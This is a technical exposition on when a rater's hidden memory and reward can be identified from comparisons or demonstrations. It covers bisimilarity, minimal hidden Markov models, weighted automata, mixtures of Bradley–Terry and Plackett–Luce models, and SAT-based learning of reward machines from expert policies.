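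Computer scientists call two models bisimilar if their states can be sorted into matching groups with equal starting probabilities. States in matching groups must have the same signal distribution and the same total probability of moving to each group. Moore's method finds these groups if it compares signal distributions instead of rewards, and total probabilities of moving to each group instead of single transitions. Renaming a model's states always gives a bisimilar model, but bisimilar models can also have different numbers of states.

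Models can have the same output without being bisimilar. Zubia and Jansen use an example in which the models make the same random choice at different times. In a similar example, a rater signals "ready", then "wait", and then either "yes" forever or "no" forever, with equal probability. In one model the rater decides before "wait", which requires separate memory states for "will say yes" and "will say no". In another the rater decides after "wait" and needs only one state for that step.

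The early-decision model has five memory states and the late-decision model has four. Merging states can't reduce the five to four, because "will say yes" and "will say no" lead to different futures. Merging can't fail in this way for a deterministic machine whose states are all reachable. The signals can't be used to tell whether the rater had already decided while waiting.

### Why the smallest model may not be unique

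When the memory is random, grouping histories by their futures no longer recovers the memory states, because a history determines only the probability of each state. The signals determine the predictions of each resulting mixture of states, but they may not determine the states themselves.

The following two models each have two memory states and start in state 1. Unlike in a hidden Markov model, the signal and the next state can be dependent given the current state. Each entry gives the probability of emitting the signal and moving to state 1, followed by the probability of emitting it and moving to state 2.

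| Current state | Model P, signal 1 | Model P, signal 0 | Model Q, signal 1 | Model Q, signal 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.4 | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.3 |

P and Q give every signal sequence the same probability, because P's state 1 behaves like Q's state 1 and P's state 2 behaves like an even mixture of Q's two states. But the models aren't renamings of each other. In state 2, P emits a 1 with probability 0.4 and Q with probability 0.2.

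For example, from state 1, P emits a 1 and moves to state 1 with probability 0.4 and to state 2 with probability 0.2. Replacing P's state 2 with the even mixture of Q's states gives 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 for Q's state 1 and 0.1 for its state 2, which match Q's entries. The other three cases work the same way. In Schönhuth's notation, S has rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5).

A model with one state emits independent signals, but here the probability of a 1 is 0.6 at first and 0.32/0.6 ≈ 0.533 after a 1. No one-state model fits, so P and Q are both minimal. Replacing the even mixture with slightly different ones gives infinitely many more minimal models.

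Requiring the signal to depend only on the current state, as in a hidden Markov model, leaves only one solution, up to renaming the states. In this solution, the two states emit a 1 with probabilities of about 0.724 and 0.276, the model stays in the same state with probability 0.6, and it starts in the first state with probability 0.724. The data are the same as before, so the uniqueness comes from the assumption about how the memory works. This assumption isn't always enough, because the four-state models of Blackwell and Koopmans satisfy it and still typically leave at least four degrees of freedom undetermined.

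### Deciding whether a given model is identifiable

Most identifiability theorems give sufficient conditions, so a model that fails them may still be identifiable. Zubia and Jansen ask whether a computer can decide if any given model is identifiable. The input is a fully specified hidden Markov model and a family of alternatives with the same number of states. The computer has to decide whether every alternative with the same output as the given model is equal to it, a renaming of it, or bisimilar to it, depending on the chosen standard.

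Whether a model is identifiable depends on the family of models under consideration. The model of the rater whose state is drawn afresh at each step isn't identifiable when the reaction probabilities are unknown, but it becomes identifiable if the observer already knows that they are 0.9 and 0.4. After a 1, the rater is more likely to have been attentive than after a 0, but the next signal is a 1 with probability 0.65 in both cases. This is possible only if both states lead to an attentive state with probability 0.5.

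Checking one rival is fairly easy. If two n-state models have different outputs, they differ on some sequence of at most 2n − 1 signals, the same bound as for reward machines. There are exponentially many such sequences, but their probability vectors span a space of at most 2n dimensions, so checking a small set of them is enough. Searching the infinite family of rivals is harder. Zubia and Jansen express this search as a system of polynomial equations and inequalities over the real numbers. They prove that the problem is in PSPACE under all three standards, so a computer can always solve it with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, though it may take a very long time.

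They also prove that the problem is hard under each standard, even with only two possible signals:

- If some probabilities are fixed and the others vary independently, apart from having to sum to 1, the problem is coNP-hard. No polynomial-time method can solve every case unless P = NP.
- If the same unknown may also appear in several places, the problem is ∀ℝ-hard. It is then at least as hard as deciding whether an arbitrary system of polynomial equations has no real solution.

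The second proof builds a model that has a rival exactly when a chosen system of equations has a solution. For example, if the system is xy = 1/4 and x + y = 1, the given model corresponds to an added dummy solution, and the rival corresponds to x = y = 1/2. A general test for identifiability would therefore also determine whether any such system has a solution.

Both kinds of restriction arise naturally when modelling a rater. A researcher might rule out certain changes of mood, or assume that the chance of losing concentration is the same in two states. But these are worst-case results, and many models are easy to check. If the memory meets the conditions of Alexandrovich and colleagues, the model is identifiable up to renaming among all models with the same number of states, and so within any smaller family. A computer can check these conditions quickly, so the hard cases are among the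 models that fail them. Zubia and Jansen prove that deciding whether a whole family is generically identifiable is also in PSPACE, but they leave open how hard it is.

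## Comparisons when the rater's memory changes at random

A hidden Markov model emits a signal at every step, but a rater who compares trajectories gives only one answer per pair. To study what can be learned from these answers when the memory changes at random, let each label σ have a transition matrix A_σ, whose entry in row u and column v is the probability that σ moves the memory from state u to state v. The reward is still r(u,σ). A deterministic reward machine is the special case in which each row of each matrix contains a single 1.

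The same trajectory can now earn different totals on different occasions, so we have to specify which total the rater compares. One kind of rater compares expected totals, averaged over the possible memory paths, while another follows one random memory path for each trajectory and compares the resulting totals. The two have different preference probabilities because the logistic function is curved, so averaging its values over memory paths gives a different result from applying it to the expected totals.

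### Expected totals as products of matrices

For a memory with n states, we can compute the expected total of a sequence by keeping a row of n + 1 numbers: the probability p of each memory state and the expected total g so far. Label σ changes (p, g) into (pA_σ, g + p·r_σ), where r_σ lists the rewards for σ in each state. Every new number is a weighted sum of the old ones, so multiplying by a matrix M_σ carries out the whole update:

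E[G(σ1σ2…σT)] = α M_σ1 M_σ2 … M_σT η.

Here α is the starting row, and the column η picks out the last number. Automata theorists call a function of this form a weighted automaton. Its matrices may contain any real numbers, including negative ones.

Logistic comparisons of expected totals determine this function on every sequence, by the same log-odds argument as for deterministic machines, but they don't determine the matrices. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace α by αQ⁻¹, each M_σ by QM_σQ⁻¹ and η by Qη. The factors of Q⁻¹ and Q cancel, so every expected total stays the same. Renaming the states is the special case of this change of basis in which Q is a permutation matrix.

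Kiefer (2020), in *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata*, proves that minimal weighted automata for the same function differ in no other way, and traces the result to Schützenberger's work of 1961. The proof uses the Hankel matrix H, an infinite version of Angluin's table of histories and continuations, in which each cell holds the value of the history followed by the continuation. *Feasability of Learning Weighted Automata on a Semiring* (2023) states Fliess's 1974 theorem that the rank of H equals the smallest number of dimensions a weighted automaton for the function can have. Suppose two automata both have this minimal size.

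1. Let F1 list the row vectors that the first automaton reaches after each history, and let B1 list the column vectors αs are multiplied by, one for each continuation. Then F1B1 = H, and likewise F2B2 = H for the second automaton.
2. All four tables have full rank, so F1 and F2 have the same column space as H. Therefore F1 = F2Q for some invertible Q, and cancelling F2 from F2QB1 = F2B2 gives QB1 = B2.
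3. Inserting a label σ between history and continuation gives F1M1B1 = F2M2B2, where M1 and M2 are the two matrices for σ. Substituting from step 2 and cancelling gives QM1 = M2Q.

Each column of B1 is the product of the matrices along one continuation, applied to η, so a row of F1 times that column gives the value of the whole sequence.

### Two raters with the same expected rewards

A change of basis usually turns probabilities into numbers that are not probabilities, but this doesn't rule out most rivals, as the following two models show. Both have one label and two memory states, and start in state 1.

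| Model | From state 1 to states 1, 2 | From state 2 to states 1, 2 | Rewards in states 1, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.75 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 1 | 1, 0.5 |

Rater A's attention comes and goes, while Rater B eventually loses half their interest and never regains it. The expected reward at step t is 0.5 + 0.5^t in both models, which gives 1, 0.75, 0.625 and so on. The two models therefore have the same expected totals, and no comparison of them can show whether the rater ever recovers.

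The two models are related by a change of basis in which B's state 2 behaves like an even mixture of A's two states. Under A, an even mixture stays even after every step and earns 0.5 on average, as B's state 2 does. Renaming the states can't relate the models because their rewards differ, and merging can't because a single memory state would earn the same reward at every step.

A and B belong to an infinite family of models that fit the same data. Let ℓ be the probability of leaving state 1, b the probability of returning, and s the reward in state 2. The expected rewards start at 1 and approach a limit of (b + ℓs)/(ℓ + b), closing a fraction ℓ + b of the remaining gap at each step. The data determine the limit and the fraction, both 0.5 here. This gives two equations, ℓ + b = 0.5 and ℓ(1 − s) = 0.25, for three unknowns.

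| Reward in state 2 | Probability of leaving state 1 | Probability of coming back |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (model B) | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 (model A) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0.125 | 0.375 |
| −4 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The rater in the last row is usually content but occasionally turns hostile. The comparisons establish only that state 2's reward is at most 0.5.

More labels don't remove this freedom. Suppose a minimal model has n memory states, a known start state, and only positive transition probabilities. We can choose a matrix Q whose rows each sum to 1 and whose first row is (1, 0, …, 0). If Q is sufficiently close to the identity, the new transition matrices QA_σQ⁻¹ still have positive entries and rows that sum to 1. With rewards Qr_σ, the new model has the same start state and the same expected totals. We can vary (n − 1)² entries of Q freely near the identity, however many labels there are. Ten memory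 states therefore give 81 continuous degrees of freedom, whereas a deterministic machine has only a finite number of renamings.

### Rivals of a deterministic machine

Some machines with random memory also give the same expected rewards as the coffee machine. Suppose that whenever the agent picks up a coffee, the rater notices with probability 0.5, and that only the latest pickup counts. Delivering a coffee whose pickup the rater noticed earns 2, and any other visit to the office earns 0. The expected reward is still 1 for a delivery and 0 for everything else. The same is true if the rater notices with probability 1/k and gives a reward of k, for any k above 1. Comparisons of expected totals therefore identify the coffee machine among deterministic machines, but they can't show that the memory is deterministic.

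A model built directly from the data may not have valid transition probabilities. Kiefer describes a standard construction that uses a block of the Hankel matrix. Applied to the expected step rewards of A and B, it gives a model whose state consists of the expected reward now and the expected reward one step later. The state starts at (1, 0.75), then moves to (0.75, 0.625) and (0.625, 0.5625). The update matrix has rows (0, −0.5) and (1, 1.5). The model predicts every expected reward correctly, but −0.5 can't be a transition probability.

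The smallest linear model can also be smaller than any memory that could produce the same rewards. Suppose the expected rewards repeat the pattern 2, 1, 0, 1. Each one equals the previous reward, minus the one before that, plus the one before that, so a linear model needs only three dimensions. A random memory with three states would need a transition matrix P with the same eigenvalues as this rule, 1, i and −i. The diagonal entries of P² would then sum to 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is impossible because P² contains only probabilities, so the rater needs four memory states.

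Zubia and Jansen point out that, for this reason, the linear methods for minimising weighted automata don't necessarily preserve probabilities. They cite a proof by Kiefer and Wachter that minimising probabilistic automata is NP-hard. Checking whether two models agree is still easy, as it is for hidden Markov models. Kiefer proves a bound which implies that if two random memories with n states each give different expected totals, their totals differ on some sequence of at most 2n + 1 labels.

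### A rater who lives through one memory path

The second kind of rater can tell A from B. Suppose this rater compares two steps with a sure total of 0, such as the empty sequence. The first step always earns 1. Under A, the second earns 1 with probability 0.75 and 0 otherwise, so the rater prefers the two steps with probability

0.75 × 0.881 + 0.25 × 0.731 = 0.843.

Under B, the total is 2 or 1.5 with equal probability, so the rater prefers the two steps with probability 0.5 × 0.881 + 0.5 × 0.818 = 0.849. A rater who compares expected totals would prefer them with probability 0.852 in both cases.

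The gap between 0.843 and 0.849 arises because the totals have a variance of 0.1875 under A and 0.0625 under B. A total's variance changes the choice probability by approximately half its value times the second derivative of the logistic function. That derivative is 0 when the options are evenly matched, approaches 0 when one is strongly favored, and never exceeds 0.097 in size. Variance therefore has little effect on any comparison, and almost none on close or very lopsided ones.

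Telling A from B with at most a 5% chance of error either way takes about 42,000 answers to this question. About 70 answers are enough to tell the constant machine from the alternating one, where the probabilities are 0.731 and 0.881. Longer sequences make A and B easier to tell apart. With three steps, their probabilities are 0.893 and 0.910, and about 3,500 answers are enough.

With unlimited data, though, comparisons can reveal the whole distribution of a total. Suppose the observer can compare a sequence with sure totals c of many known sizes, and that the sequence earns g with probability p_g. Writing x for e^c, the probability that the rater prefers the sequence is

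Σ_g p_g e^g / (e^g + x).

This is a rational function of x with a pole at −e^g for every possible total g, and the residue at each pole gives p_g. No other distribution with finitely many totals produces the same function. If there are at most K possible totals, 2K − 1 different sure totals are enough to determine the distribution. For two steps under A or B, three would be enough. But the argument applies only when the rater is logistic with a known noise level and the reference trajectories have totals that don't depend on the random memory.

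Random memory also has an effect that an observer can detect without knowing the totals. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. Under A, the log-odds are 1 for one step over none and 0.723 for two steps over one, which sum to 1.723, but the direct comparison of two steps with none gives 1.683. This mismatch shows that no single set of totals fits, but it doesn't identify the cause, because raters with different tastes or noise that isn't logistic can produce the same mismatch.

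### One verdict per memory path

The identifiability theorems for hidden Markov models don't apply to this rater, because they rely on several signals from the same memory path. Schönhuth, for instance, recovers the model from the joint probabilities of whole strings of signals. Here, a verdict on a trajectory is a single bit, and the next verdict comes from a fresh path. If the two paths in a comparison are independent, the choice probability depends only on the separate distribution of each total, so comparisons can't reveal how the total after one step relates to the total after two.

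Suppose episodes have at most two steps, and consider two raters:

- The coin-flipping rater gives each step a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, independently.
- The compensating rater also gives the first step 1 or 0 with equal probability. After a 0, the second step always earns 1. After a 1, it earns 1 or −1 with equal probability.

For both raters, the total after one step is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the total after two steps is 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Every comparison outcome therefore has the same probability under both raters, although only the compensating rater's second reward depends on its first.

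Asking for a verdict after each step of the same path distinguishes the coin-flipping rater from the compensating one. Suppose the rater compares the total so far with 0 both times, with independent noise. The probability of a favourable verdict at each step is the same for both raters, 0.616 after one step and 0.711 after two. But the probability that both verdicts are favourable is 0.448 for the coin-flipping rater and 0.435 for the compensating one.

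Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove a general result of this kind about disagreement between people. In their model, each annotator has a fixed hidden type and answers +1 or −1. For a given question, single anonymous answers determine the average answer μ but not the persistent disagreement τ, which is the variance across types of the average answer. An even split could come from identical people who answer at random, from two opposed groups whose members never change their answers, or from people with no preference whom the interface forces to choose.

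Two answers from the same annotator determine τ, which is their covariance. Equivalently, the rate at which two different people disagree exceeds the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves by τ/2. This also applies to the choice between two steps and a sure 0 if we treat a memory path as the hidden type. A rater who judges the same experience twice has τ = 0.017 under A and 0.004 under B. The result assumes that the two answers are independent given the type. A rater who remembers their first answer and repeats it would break this assumption and make the disagreement look more persistent than it is.

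This theorem is so negative because it treats each question separately. The argument from sure totals can recover more from single answers because it relies on the assumption that one logistic function links the answers to many questions. The distribution it recovers is wrong if that assumption is wrong.

### Feedback during the episode

Kausik and colleagues' framework covers both kinds of uncertainty about a rater: a hidden internal state and feedback at several points. At step h, the agent sees the environment's state s_h and takes an action a_h. The rater's internal state u_h follows a distribution that can depend on everything so far, including earlier internal states. The reward r_h(s_h, u_h, a_h) depends on all three. At each step in a chosen set, the rater gives feedback on the reward at that step, either a noisy score for one trajectory or a noisy verdict on the difference between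 two. In the usual setting, with one verdict at the end, the set contains only the last step, whose reward covers the whole trajectory.

Their first lemma explains why much of the hidden dynamics doesn't matter to an agent that maximises expected reward. A policy's value depends only on the distribution of each internal state u_h given the observed history up to step h, not on how internal states at different steps depend on each other. This is because the expected total reward is a sum of expected step rewards, each involving one internal state, and the policy can't react to internal states directly, since it sees only the history.

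For example, one rater could draw a good or bad mood at the start and keep it, while another redraws it at every step. If each step gives a reward of 1 in a good mood and 0 in a bad mood, both raters have the same expected total for every policy. The lemma doesn't extend to comparisons of realised totals. A rater prefers two steps to a sure total of 0 with probability 0.690 if the mood is fixed and 0.711 if it is redrawn at each step.

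By the same reasoning, confusing A with B is harmless for an agent that sees only labels, because every policy has the same value under both. The confusion would matter to an agent that could observe the rater's memory or aimed to avoid bad outcomes, and to anyone asking whether the rater recovers.

Kausik and colleagues' learning guarantees assume that the observed history determines the internal state, so they don't cover random memory, but they do show how much intermediate feedback can speed up learning. Their example is a combination lock with H digits and A options per digit, which clicks faintly as long as every digit so far is correct. If feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm's regret (the reward it loses while learning) grows at least in proportion to √(A^H T) over T episodes. With feedback after each digit, a learner can find the digits one at a time, and the measure of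 difficulty in their bound falls from at least A^H − 2 to A. For four digits with ten options each, it falls from at least 9,998 to 10.

With random memory, intermediate feedback can also make the model identifiable. Suppose the rater judges every step of one path against a step with a known reward. The verdicts then form a hidden Markov model whose transitions depend on the labels. Suppose also that no set of smaller matrices gives the same probabilities, and that some label σ has an invertible transition matrix and a different reward in each memory state. If sequences that repeat σ require all n dimensions on their own, the calculation that identifies hidden Markov models up to renaming applies to them and shows that the change of basis Q must be a permutation. The same Q applies to every other label, so the model is identifiable up to renaming. A and B both meet these conditions, and verdicts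 on three successive steps are enough to tell them apart.

### Clips that start in an unknown memory state

Raters often see short clips from the middle of a trajectory. Even if the memory updates deterministically, the observer may not know which state it was in when the clip began. If both clips start in the same memory state u, which occurs with probability p_u, then

P(w preferred to w′) = Σ_u p_u / (1 + e^−(G_u(w) − G_u(w′))),

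where G_u(w) is the total of w from state u. This is a mixture of Bradley–Terry models with one component per memory state. If each clip has its own starting state, the sum runs over pairs of states, and results about ordinary mixtures don't apply directly.

In the coffee example, suppose the agent is already carrying a coffee at the start of 30% of clips. The clip o earns 1 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so the rater prefers it to n with probability 0.569. An observer who assumed an empty-handed start would conclude that entering the office without a coffee earns 0.28. Here the observer can correct the mistake if they know the machine's structure. The clip co earns the same reward from either starting state, so comparing it with n gives the reward for a delivery. Comparing o with n then gives the 30% share of clips that start with a coffee.

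Giving both clips the same opening can remove the uncertainty. If they start in the same memory state and begin with o, the reward for that first label cancels, and the agent is empty-handed afterwards in either case.

Without such structure, the observer has to separate the components using choice probabilities alone. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* that two components are generically identifiable, up to swapping them, if the rater compares every pair from a set of at least five items. With n items, each component has n − 1 free utilities, so with the mixing probability there are 2n − 1 unknowns. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives one equation. Four items are too few because they give six equations for seven unknowns, while five items give ten equations for nine unknowns.

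Having enough equations doesn't guarantee a unique solution, so the proof turns them into polynomials. For one choice of utilities for five items, a computer algebra system confirms that there are only two solutions, the true one and a copy with its components swapped. A theorem from algebraic geometry then extends this count to almost all parameter values. Each further item adds equations that are linear in its two unknown strengths, and these equations almost always have one solution.

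Some of the exceptions are natural cases, such as this example from Zhang and colleagues, restated in terms of moods. Suppose good and bad moods are equally likely, two clips both earn k in a good mood and −k in a bad one, and all other clips earn 0. Then every comparison probability is exactly 0.5. The same is true if the second clip instead earns −k in a good mood and k in a bad one, or if the rater has no moods and is indifferent between all clips.

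Generic identifiability of the mixture doesn't guarantee that a reward machine is identifiable. The theorem treats utilities as free numbers, but a machine computes the totals of many clips from a few rewards, and these totals may all lie in the exceptional set. The theorem also covers only two-component mixtures, and the identifiability of larger Bradley–Terry mixtures remains largely open.

Richer answers help because they contain several judgements from one memory state. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by treating each ranking as a choice of the best item, then the best of the rest, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) proves that two components are identifiable with at least four items when raters name their top three in order. Zhang and colleagues show that four items are also enough to identify two components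 if the rater picks the best of three each time.

For complete rankings of n items, where n is at least 6, Fang and colleagues report that mixtures of Plackett-Luce models are generically identifiable with up to ⌊(n − 2)/2⌋! components, or 24 components for ten items. But with at least (n + 1)/2 components, some parameter values are not identifiable. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) proves this by constructing two different mixtures that give every ranking the same probability.

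If an observer ignores the mixture and fits a single reward, the result depends on which clips the raters saw. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* for people of different types, where a person's type plays the same role as the starting memory state here. The fitted reward ranks items by Borda count, the probability that a random rater prefers an item to a random alternative from the dataset.

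Shirali and colleagues give an example in which two equally common types of rater assign three responses rewards of 6, 1, 4 and 3, 9, 4. The second response has the highest average reward, 5. But when the third response's share of the alternatives rises from 2% to 4%, the fitted model goes from ranking the second response above the first to ranking it below. Unlimited data doesn't fix this, because the fitted model does not estimate average reward. They find that pairing each answer with another from the same person allows a first-order correction. For a rater with a hidden memory, the second answer would have to come from the same memory state as the first, before another label changes that state.

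## Memory transitions that the environment never reaches

Even if the memory is deterministic and the rater is logistic, comparisons of recorded trajectories cover only the label sequences that the environment can produce. Suppose the coffee task takes place on a one-way loop of three cells. A coffee dispenser (label c) leads to a corridor (n), where the agent can wait or go on to the office (o). From the office it can go to the dispenser or straight to the corridor. The agent can start in any cell. Once it has a coffee, it must pass through the office before reaching the dispenser again, so c never occurs while the memory state is "carrying".

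If the observer knows that the machine has at most two memory states, comparisons of each sequence with its own extension determine five of the six rows in the machine's table. They don't determine the row for c in "carrying", because any reward and either next memory state would fit. Infinitely many two-state machines, none a renaming of another, therefore agree with every comparison.

### Smallest machines that disagree

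Engineers call a machine with blank entries "incompletely specified". Blanks make it unclear which histories should share a memory state. Suppose an agent picks up strong coffee, weak coffee or tea, then makes one delivery, which ends the episode. Coffee can go only to the office, where strong coffee earns 2 and weak coffee earns 1. Tea can go only to the library, where it earns 3.

Strong and weak coffee need different memory states, because a visit to the office distinguishes them. Tea can share a state with either, since no delivery that is possible after tea is also possible after coffee. The start can also share a state with either, since no episode begins with a delivery. This gives four ways to assign two memory states, even before the remaining blanks are filled in. The machine predicts that whichever coffee shares a state with tea would earn 3 at the library.

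When all sequences are available, histories fall into classes that serve as the memory states. Here, tea is compatible with both strong coffee and weak coffee, but the two coffees are not compatible with each other, so there are no such classes. Finding a smallest machine therefore means choosing among groupings, and a choice that looks good early can force extra states later.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that, given a finite list of sequences with yes-or-no answers, it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton with at most k states gives those answers. This result carries over to reward machines. Suppose we add a final label "ask" to each listed sequence, with a reward of 1 for yes and 0 for no, and set all other rewards to 0. Suppose also that the environment produces only these sequences and their beginnings. Then some reward machine with at most k memory states fits the step rewards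 if and only if some automaton with at most k states fits the answers, because we can count a state as a "yes" state if "ask" earns 1 there. Finding a smallest machine is therefore hard in general, even if the observer knows every step reward exactly.

### Inferring memory from behaviour

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) gives the closest existing theory, which uses an expert's behaviour instead of comparisons. The expert knows the memory state and acts optimally. The observer sees the environment's states and the expert's actions, but not the rewards or memory states. Each environment state has one known label.

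The expert maximises discounted reward plus λ times the entropy of its action choices, which is a bonus for acting randomly. This makes the optimal policy unique and gives every action a positive probability, with better actions more likely. If π(a|s,u) is the probability of action a in environment state s and memory state u, the observer can learn

π_PTP(a|s,w) = π(a|s,u), where u is the memory state after the label sequence w.

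The prefix tree policy covers every sequence w that the environment can produce and every state s in which w can end. Two reward machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if their optimal policies give the same prefix tree policy. Machines with equal step rewards are always policy-equivalent, and so are many others, including machines that differ by a potential.

If the expert behaves differently in the same environment state after two histories, the histories must lead to different memory states, since π depends only on s and u. Shehab and colleagues call such a pair a negative example. On the loop, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1, an expert in the corridor goes on to the office with probability 0.55 if it is carrying a coffee and 0.51 if it isn't. The histories cn and n are therefore a negative example.

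If the expert behaves the same after two histories, that doesn't show that its memory is the same. At the dispenser, for example, the expert has only one way to go, so it acts the same whatever it remembers. Some histories also can't be compared directly. Each environment state has only one label, so the histories c and o never end in the same state, and the observer has to compare longer histories such as cn and on.

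The argument also requires that the expert can see the environment's state. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes a task in which eating a cookie earns 1 and everything else earns 0. A machine with one state predicts this reward perfectly, but it does not help an agent that has to remember things about an environment it can only partly see. An observer who attributed that agent's memory to its reward would infer a machine with too many states.

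### Searching for a machine with a solver

Shehab and colleagues turn the search into a satisfiability problem. For n candidate memory states, a true-or-false variable records whether label σ leads from state i to state j. The constraints require each state to have exactly one successor per label and the two histories in every negative example to end in different states. The search starts with n = 1 and adds a state whenever the constraints have no solution.

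On the loop, one state fails immediately. With two states, there are 2^6 = 64 possible tables of updates. The expert's behaviour in the corridor rules out all but two of them:

| Histories with different behaviour | Consequence | Tables left |
|---|---|---|
| n and cn | c leads from state 1 to state 2, and n keeps the two states apart | 16 |
| nn and cn | n leaves both states in place | 8 |
| on and cn | o leaves state 1 in place | 4 |
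| cnon and cn | o leads from state 2 to state 1 | 2 |

The last two tables differ only in where c leads from state 2, which is the same blank that comparisons left open.

An optional constraint would determine the missing transition. A machine is non-stuttering if any label that leads into a memory state also keeps the machine there when the label repeats. Since c leads into state 2, another c must keep the machine in state 2, as in the true coffee machine. This choice comes from the assumption rather than the data, and it would be wrong for a rater who counts the cups on a tray.

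After the solver finds the updates, a separate step searches for rewards that make the observed policy optimal. Only this step uses the environment's transition probabilities and the assumption that the expert acts optimally.

### How long the histories must be

The bound of 2N − 1 labels for machines with at most N states fails here, because the environment may force long detours between informative labels. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of up to |S|·u_max² labels are enough, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is the limit on memory states. Longer histories rule out no further candidates with at most u_max states. The proof works by removing cycles:

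1. Run the environment, the true machine and a candidate machine side by side. There are at most |S|·u_max² combinations of environment state, true memory state and candidate memory state.
2. Suppose the candidate satisfies every negative example within the bound but violates a longer one. Then there are histories w and w′ after which the expert behaves differently in some state s, although the candidate sends both to the same memory state.
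3. If w has more labels than there are combinations, its path visits some combination twice. Cut out the part between the two visits. What remains is still a path that the environment can produce, and it ends in the same combination. Repeat this until w is within the bound, and do the same for w′.
4. The shortened histories lead to the same true memory states as before, so the expert still behaves differently in s. The candidate still sends both to one memory state, so it violates a negative example within the bound, which contradicts step 2.

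If the observer has step rewards from comparisons, Moore's method gives a smaller bound on the number of labels needed to tell two machines apart. The method pairs every memory state of both machines with every environment state, which gives at most 2|S|·u_max pairs. It starts with one class per environment state and separates pairs in the same class whenever a possible next step earns different rewards or leads to different classes. As before, each round that separates any pairs adds at least one class, so there are at most |S|(2u_max − 1) such rounds. One more label is needed to bring the agent into its first environment state. For 16 environment states and four memory states, the bound is 113 labels, compared with 256 for behaviour.

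### Patrolling rooms and stacking blocks

Much shorter histories were enough in most of the tests by Shehab and colleagues. In the patrol task, an agent on a four-by-four grid visits rooms A, B, C and D in order. In the stacking tasks, a robot has to arrange three blocks into certain configurations in order.

| Task | Environment states | Memory states allowed | Bound | Length used | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
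| Patrol | 16 | 4 | 256 | 6 | 6 |
| Patrol with a hallway | 9 | 4 | 144 | 9 | one, up to renaming |
| Stacking | 60 | 3 | 540 | 9 | 2 |
| Stacking with a forbidden configuration | 60 | 3 | 540 | 8 | one, up to renaming |
| Stacking with a forbidden configuration | 60 | 4 | 960 | 8 | more than 1,000 |

All six patrol solutions and both stacking solutions are renamings of their task's true machine. Adding a hallway cell (H) between rooms lengthens the shortest sequence that reaches the last memory state from ABC to AHBHC.

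The general problem is NP-hard, but the solver took less than seven seconds in every test for which Shehab and colleagues list times. The non-stuttering constraint makes repeated labels redundant, which reduced the number of negative examples in the patrol task from 168,341 to 7,264.

### When success and failure look the same

The task with a forbidden configuration has four memory states, two of which are absorbing, meaning the machine never leaves them. A robot that completes both stacks in order earns 1 forever. A robot that passes through the forbidden configuration earns 0.2 once and then 0 forever. Nothing the robot does in either absorbing state affects its reward, so it acts uniformly at random in both.

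Three memory states can therefore reproduce the behaviour. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at the successful step and every later one is worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 at that step. A single absorbing state is enough if success earns 100 on entry, the forbidden configuration earns 0.2 on entry, and every later step earns 0. This change is equivalent to applying a potential of 100 to the success state and then doing an ordinary merge. Comparisons of infinite discounted trajectories can't detect it either, because it preserves every trajectory's total discounted reward.

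When the solver may use four states, it can split the absorbing state in many ways. Under each label, the two halves can stay apart or both lead to the same half without affecting behaviour, and each choice gives another solution. Longer histories can't separate the halves, because the robot acts the same in both forever. Shehab and colleagues, however, take the large number of solutions as a sign that recovering the four-state machine requires longer histories.

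Comparing trajectories of different lengths separates them easily. A rater prefers one more step to stopping with probability 0.731 after a success, because the step earns a reward of 1, and with probability 0.5 after a failure.

### When the environment records the memory

The search can also miss a memory because the environment's state already records it. Suppose an agent can walk freely between the dispenser and the office and stand still in the corridor. The dispenser locks after each pickup until the agent next visits the office. The environment's state includes the lock, so it shows whether the agent is carrying a coffee. All histories that end in the same environment state lead to the same behaviour, so there are no negative examples of any length, and the solver returns a single memory state.

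But no reward that depends only on the label produces this behaviour. In a deterministic environment, the optimal policy satisfies λ ln π(a|s) = r + γV(s′) − V(s), where s′ is the next state and V is the optimal value function. If two rewards give the same policy, subtracting their equations shows that they differ by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where Φ is the difference between their value functions. Suppose a memoryless reward that assigns k to n and b to o gave the same policy as the true reward.

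1. Standing still in a corridor cell truly earns 0, so k = (γ − 1)Φ there. Φ therefore has the same value in every corridor cell, whether the dispenser is locked or not.
2. Stepping from the corridor into the office leads to the same environment state with or without a coffee, since the visit unlocks the dispenser. The memoryless reward must therefore differ from the true one by the same amount in both cases.
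3. The difference is b − 1 with a coffee and b without one, which is a contradiction.

So the smallest memory that fits the behaviour may have no suitable rewards, and the solver would have to try more memory states. The proof by Shehab and colleagues covers the memory updates and the policy but doesn't rule out this problem. The problem disappears if rewards may also depend on the environment's state and the action, which their framework permits. A reward of λ ln π(a|s) for each action then makes the observed policy optimal with a single memory state.

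### Learning from a finite number of demonstrations

In the journal version of their paper, Shehab and colleagues extend the method to finite demonstrations. They estimate the policy by counting how often the expert takes each action, and accept a negative example only if sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between the estimates for two histories. With |A| actions and n visits, an estimated action distribution is within ε of the true one with probability at least 1 − (2^|A| − 2)e^(−nε²/2). They set ε to half the distance between the two estimates and require the error probabilities for the two histories to sum to at most α.

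This can take many demonstrations. In the corridor on the loop, the probabilities 0.55 and 0.51 give an ε of about 0.043. With α = 0.05, the observer needs about 4,700 visits to the corridor after each of the two histories.

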